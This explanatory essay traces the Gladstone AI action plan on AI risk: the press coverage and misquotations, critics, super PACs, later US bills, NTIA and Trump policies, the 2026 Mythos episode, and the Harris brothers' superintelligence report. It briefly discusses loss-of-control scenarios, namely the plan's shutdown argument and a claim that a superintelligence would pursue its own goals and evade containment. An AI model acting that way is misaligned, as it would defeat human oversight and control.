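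The largest gap is China. The plan called for the United States and its allies to jointly limit the spread of advanced AI technology, and for the world to agree to a common set of limits. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign a treaty written by countries that were cutting off its supply of chips. If China stayed out, a strict American compute limit would give it time to catch up, unless the allies could cut off its supply and China could not make good chips itself. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, but Mowshowitz found nothing in Gladstone's plan about what China would get.

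## How did the press, critics and governments respond?

Several outlets retold TIME's exclusive less carefully than Perrigo had written it. Articles that drew on TIME included Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, Common Dreams' *State Department-Commissioned Report Warns AI Could Be an 'Extinction-Level' Threat*, the Daily Mail's *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat* (2024) and one from the technology site TweakTown. CNN's Egan did more original reporting, speaking to Jeremie Harris on 12 March and getting replies from the State Department and the White House.

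The outlets differed in how closely they tied the action plan to the government:

| Outlet | Headline | Text | State Department disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | "Government-Commissioned Report" | "commissioned by the U.S. government" | Yes |
| CNN | "State Dept.-commissioned report" | "commissioned by the US State Department" | Yes, from an official |
| Daily Mail | "State Department report" | "US State Department-funded study" | Yes |
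| Common Dreams | "State Department-Commissioned Report" | "commissioned by the U.S. State Department" | No |
| Fox Business | "US-funded report" | "government-commissioned report" | No |
| TweakTown | "US government warns" (in the web address) | "commissioned by" at first, then "The US State Department report" | No |

Every story said somewhere that the government had paid for the plan. Writers who wanted a shorter name dropped "commissioned", and within a week a consultant's study had become "the State Department report". The missing disclaimer mattered more, because someone who read only Fox Business would know who paid but would not learn that the department had declined to endorse the result.

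Several outlets also moved quotations from one proposal to another. Greg Allen, the think-tank expert, had told TIME that a ban on training above a set limit was "extremely unlikely" to be adopted. TweakTown printed his answer right after a sentence about outlawing open-source models, and Common Dreams used it to cast doubt on a new federal agency. The Daily Mail took Edouard Harris's remark that banning open weights was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and applied it to chip controls. TweakTown also wrote that the plan recommends making it illegal to open-source powerful models, whereas TIME had written that the authorities should urgently consider doing so.

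White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson told CNN that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" to gain AI's benefits and manage its risks. She said the administration would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, but she did not discuss any of the report's proposals. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but it gave no official the power to refuse them permission.

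### The critics and the super PAC

In reactions VentureBeat collected on 12 March, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question" on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Harris's interest in it is weak evidence of anything, because Gladstone's plan openly makes a more careful version of the same argument.

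Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but directed VentureBeat to a post that apparently mocked the plan's survey as unscientific. One commenter on the post thought a Twitter poll would be more representative. The criticism is fair when applied to the 4% to 20% estimates, which came from a handful of contacts. Within a day of the article, William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, attributed to TIME the "very silly claim" that open-source AI will cause human extinction. Perrigo had not written that, and the worst case he reported concerned advanced AI in general.

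The plan's supporters had reservations. David Bader, a computer scientist whom TheStreet interviewed, thought the plan was good despite the hype, and Mowshowitz backed its structure but rejected its numbers.

The harshest attack came that week in a Daily Beast opinion piece, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. It presented the plan as one product of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and now focuses heavily on AI risk. Its case against Gladstone was that Edouard Harris had posted on LessWrong for years and had collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could kill everyone. The columnist conceded that the nature of the collaboration was "unclear". Harris had denied being an effective altruist, and he did not answer the columnist's request for comment.

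Most of the column was about other people and organisations. They included the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had advised on Biden's order and had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher in line for a post at the government's AI Safety Institute, who put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at about even. The Daily Beast later corrected the column's account of RAND's role in Biden's order and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chief executive's role in a Senate forum on AI.

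None of this bears on whether the plan is right. The columnist also described the movement as believing that AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, but the plan's argument about shutdown doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The columnist was more justified in asking whom the government listens to, though Gladstone's briefings were a better example than Harris's forum posts. Gladstone had briefed the same State Department bureau that later advertised the study and awarded it to Gladstone. This is ordinary in Washington, but a company that has spent a year warning officials about a danger is unlikely to report that the danger is small.

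Jeremie Harris gave VentureBeat a different account. He said the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis" and that agencies often commission such work when they lack the expertise themselves. He also said Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with "a vested interest in the outcome". No source contradicts him about the funding, but financial independence doesn't make an analyst neutral, and the brothers had formed their view of AI risk well before the department hired them.

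VentureBeat had asked because Mark Beall, the plan's third author, had left Gladstone to start a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Beall's launched on 11 March, the day the plan came out, and he believed it was the first devoted to AI safety. He said it had secured initial funding and would run a national campaign to educate voters, and the group told TIME that it wanted safety legislation by the end of 2024. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and Beall presented the group as bipartisan.

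Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had no part in choosing the launch date. That may well be true, but Beall could still have chosen it to fit the plan's release. Beall himself connected the launch to the plan, praising Gladstone's "academic paper" and adding, "now, the real work begins". Readers of the plan were entitled to know that one of its three authors was already raising money to campaign for AI safety laws, and TIME did report it.

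Congress passed no such law in 2024, and the super PAC seems to have had little influence after its launch. Steinhauser later founded the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. According to the *Alliance for Secure AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the group opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and later launched a website that tracks job losses attributed to AI.

Beall had hoped to raise "millions". Much larger sums arrived later, first from opponents of stronger AI oversight. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with $100 million or more, according to Gizmodo. By June 2026 Public First Action, a group that favours stronger oversight, had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).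 Anthropic had given $20 million of that.

### What governments did instead

The proposal closest to Gladstone's came from another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. On 9 April 2024, four weeks after TIME's story, it published a model bill (a draft for legislators to adopt) that would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The agency's name and abbreviation, FAISA, are almost identical to those Gladstone proposed, which suggests a common origin, but no source shows who borrowed from whom.

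*A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, Mowshowitz's review, goes through the bill clause by clause. Developers of a "medium-concern" model, trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP, would register their plans and test the model every month. If it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, they would have to stop training because the model would count as "high-concern". High-concern models would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The bill would require further countermeasures for the most worrying systems. It would also exempt existing systems and let the agency require insurance, avoiding two of the problems Mowshowitz had found in Gladstone's version.

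Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", a legal term for rules that block speech before it is published. Mowshowitz dismissed this as crying wolf, but he was seriously worried that a company could follow every rule and still be refused, because the agency would score applicants partly on their reputation. Officials could use that discretion to stop a reckless lab, or to favour insiders and punish a company the president disliked. The agency Gladstone proposed would have raised the same problem. Congress did not enact the bill.

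In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA agreed with Gladstone that open models are easy to strip of safeguards and impossible to recall. But it judged the case for restrictions by marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

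Gladstone and NTIA disagreed about what to do while the evidence was missing. Gladstone wanted early controls to give researchers time to measure the danger, while NTIA wanted evidence of danger first. NTIA admitted that, under its approach, the evidence might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. The weakness of Gladstone's approach is that a ban imposed without evidence has no obvious end point.

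President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the policy that Patterson had offered as the White House's answer. Three days later he ordered a new strategy, which the White House published in July as *America's AI Action Plan*. It describes a race for "global dominance" that America must win. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan directs agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI development and encourages open-weight models.

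On other points the strategy was closer to Gladstone's recommendations. It called for research on controlling AI systems, better protection of AI companies against spies, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and joint export controls with allies. It also proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, a milder measure than the on-chip monitoring Gladstone had wanted. More than 10,000 people and organisations had responded to the government's request for ideas, so the overlap is poor evidence that Gladstone influenced the strategy.

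Some states went further than Washington, but only on transparency. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. Neither law creates a licensing system or caps compute. The RAISE Act's co-sponsor, Alex Bores, became Leading the Future's first target when he ran for Congress. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and by spring 2026 his administration was trying to stop new ones even in Republican states.

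### Mythos and Allen's forecast

In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently feared that those abilities would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no statutory power to block the release and no set threshold for when to try. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with an administration that had already designated it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

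Gladstone had proposed a formal licensing system. Developers would have known the rules before spending money on training and could have sued over an emergency order that proved unjustified. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the request. In June, the government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Those controls at least used a legal power, though Congress had not designed it for licensing AI models.

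Allen's main forecast, that the government was unlikely to outlaw large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock", had held as of December 2026. He had also doubted that Washington would give up its reporting thresholds, but it did so ten months after he spoke, when Trump revoked Biden's order after winning the election. The change of government moved policy further from a cap.

Mythos is the best candidate so far for the shock Allen had in mind. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) wrote that the release of such models is now a "national security event" and that companies no longer give the public their best ones. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, published the article on its website, so alarm about AI had spread well beyond the people The Daily Beast called doomers. Even so, the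 government restricted who could use a finished model but did not restrict training. A shock of this size was evidently not enough to produce a cap, though Allen never said it would be. Nobody yet knows how Congress would react to an AI disaster that killed many people.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far beyond human ability, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits would criminalize some of today's AI. Mowshowitz had similarly complained that Gladstone's example ceiling would have outlawed GPT-4. The bill has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

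### Gladstone's second report

By then the Harris brothers had moved on to a different proposal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They spent a year on the paper and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including intelligence officers and former special forces operators.

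Much of the report concerns physical security. In November 2024 the brothers toured an AI data centre worth about $2 billion with former operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The published version blacks out the method, so outsiders cannot check the operator's estimate. Even so, this was better evidence than the brothers ever had for loss of control, because the operator and the security chief both had relevant experience and neither was predicting how a future machine would behave.

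Their claims about spying had also grown stronger. In 2024 they had expected attempts to steal models to succeed. They now reported that, according to lab insiders, foreign states had been stealing leading models' weights "regularly". They judged all the American frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had spies or hackers inside. They cited several public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms. These cases show that China tries to steal from labs and sometimes succeeds, but the claim about every lab still depends largely on unnamed sources.

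The brothers' recommendations to the government changed most on China. In 2024 they wanted a treaty and hoped that technology built into chips could help verify it. A year later they wrote that tamper-proof monitoring on chips was "years away" and that any deal based on trusting Beijing was impossible for now. They argued that America could succeed only by building and keeping a large lead. It should delay China's progress, secure its own labs against theft, and only then advance towards a superintelligence it can control.

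Mowshowitz had asked why China would sign the treaty in the first plan, and this answers him by assuming that for now it won't. It also weakens the case for a compute cap, because a country that stops at a fixed limit gives its rival time to catch up. The brothers don't describe this as a change of mind, and they still feared losing control. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said that a superintelligence built with current methods might give its owner little advantage, because it would pursue its own goals. He compared people trying to contain one to a toddler trying to contain an adult.

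The two positions are consistent only if America uses its lead to slow down near the end and solve the control problem. Harris and Harris make that argument, and warn that pushing ahead without the necessary tools could "create more problems than it solves". But a government that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stay ahead would find it hard to stop, and China would have strong reasons to speed up or retaliate if America tried to hold it back. The brothers accept that their approach risks escalation, but reply that the present course does too. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, saw the same findings as a reason to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China, even if the odds of success were poor.

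Harris and Harris also wanted much better intelligence on Chinese AI. They wrote that if American officials knew how far China had got, the United States might be able to decide against building superintelligence, an option it currently lacks.
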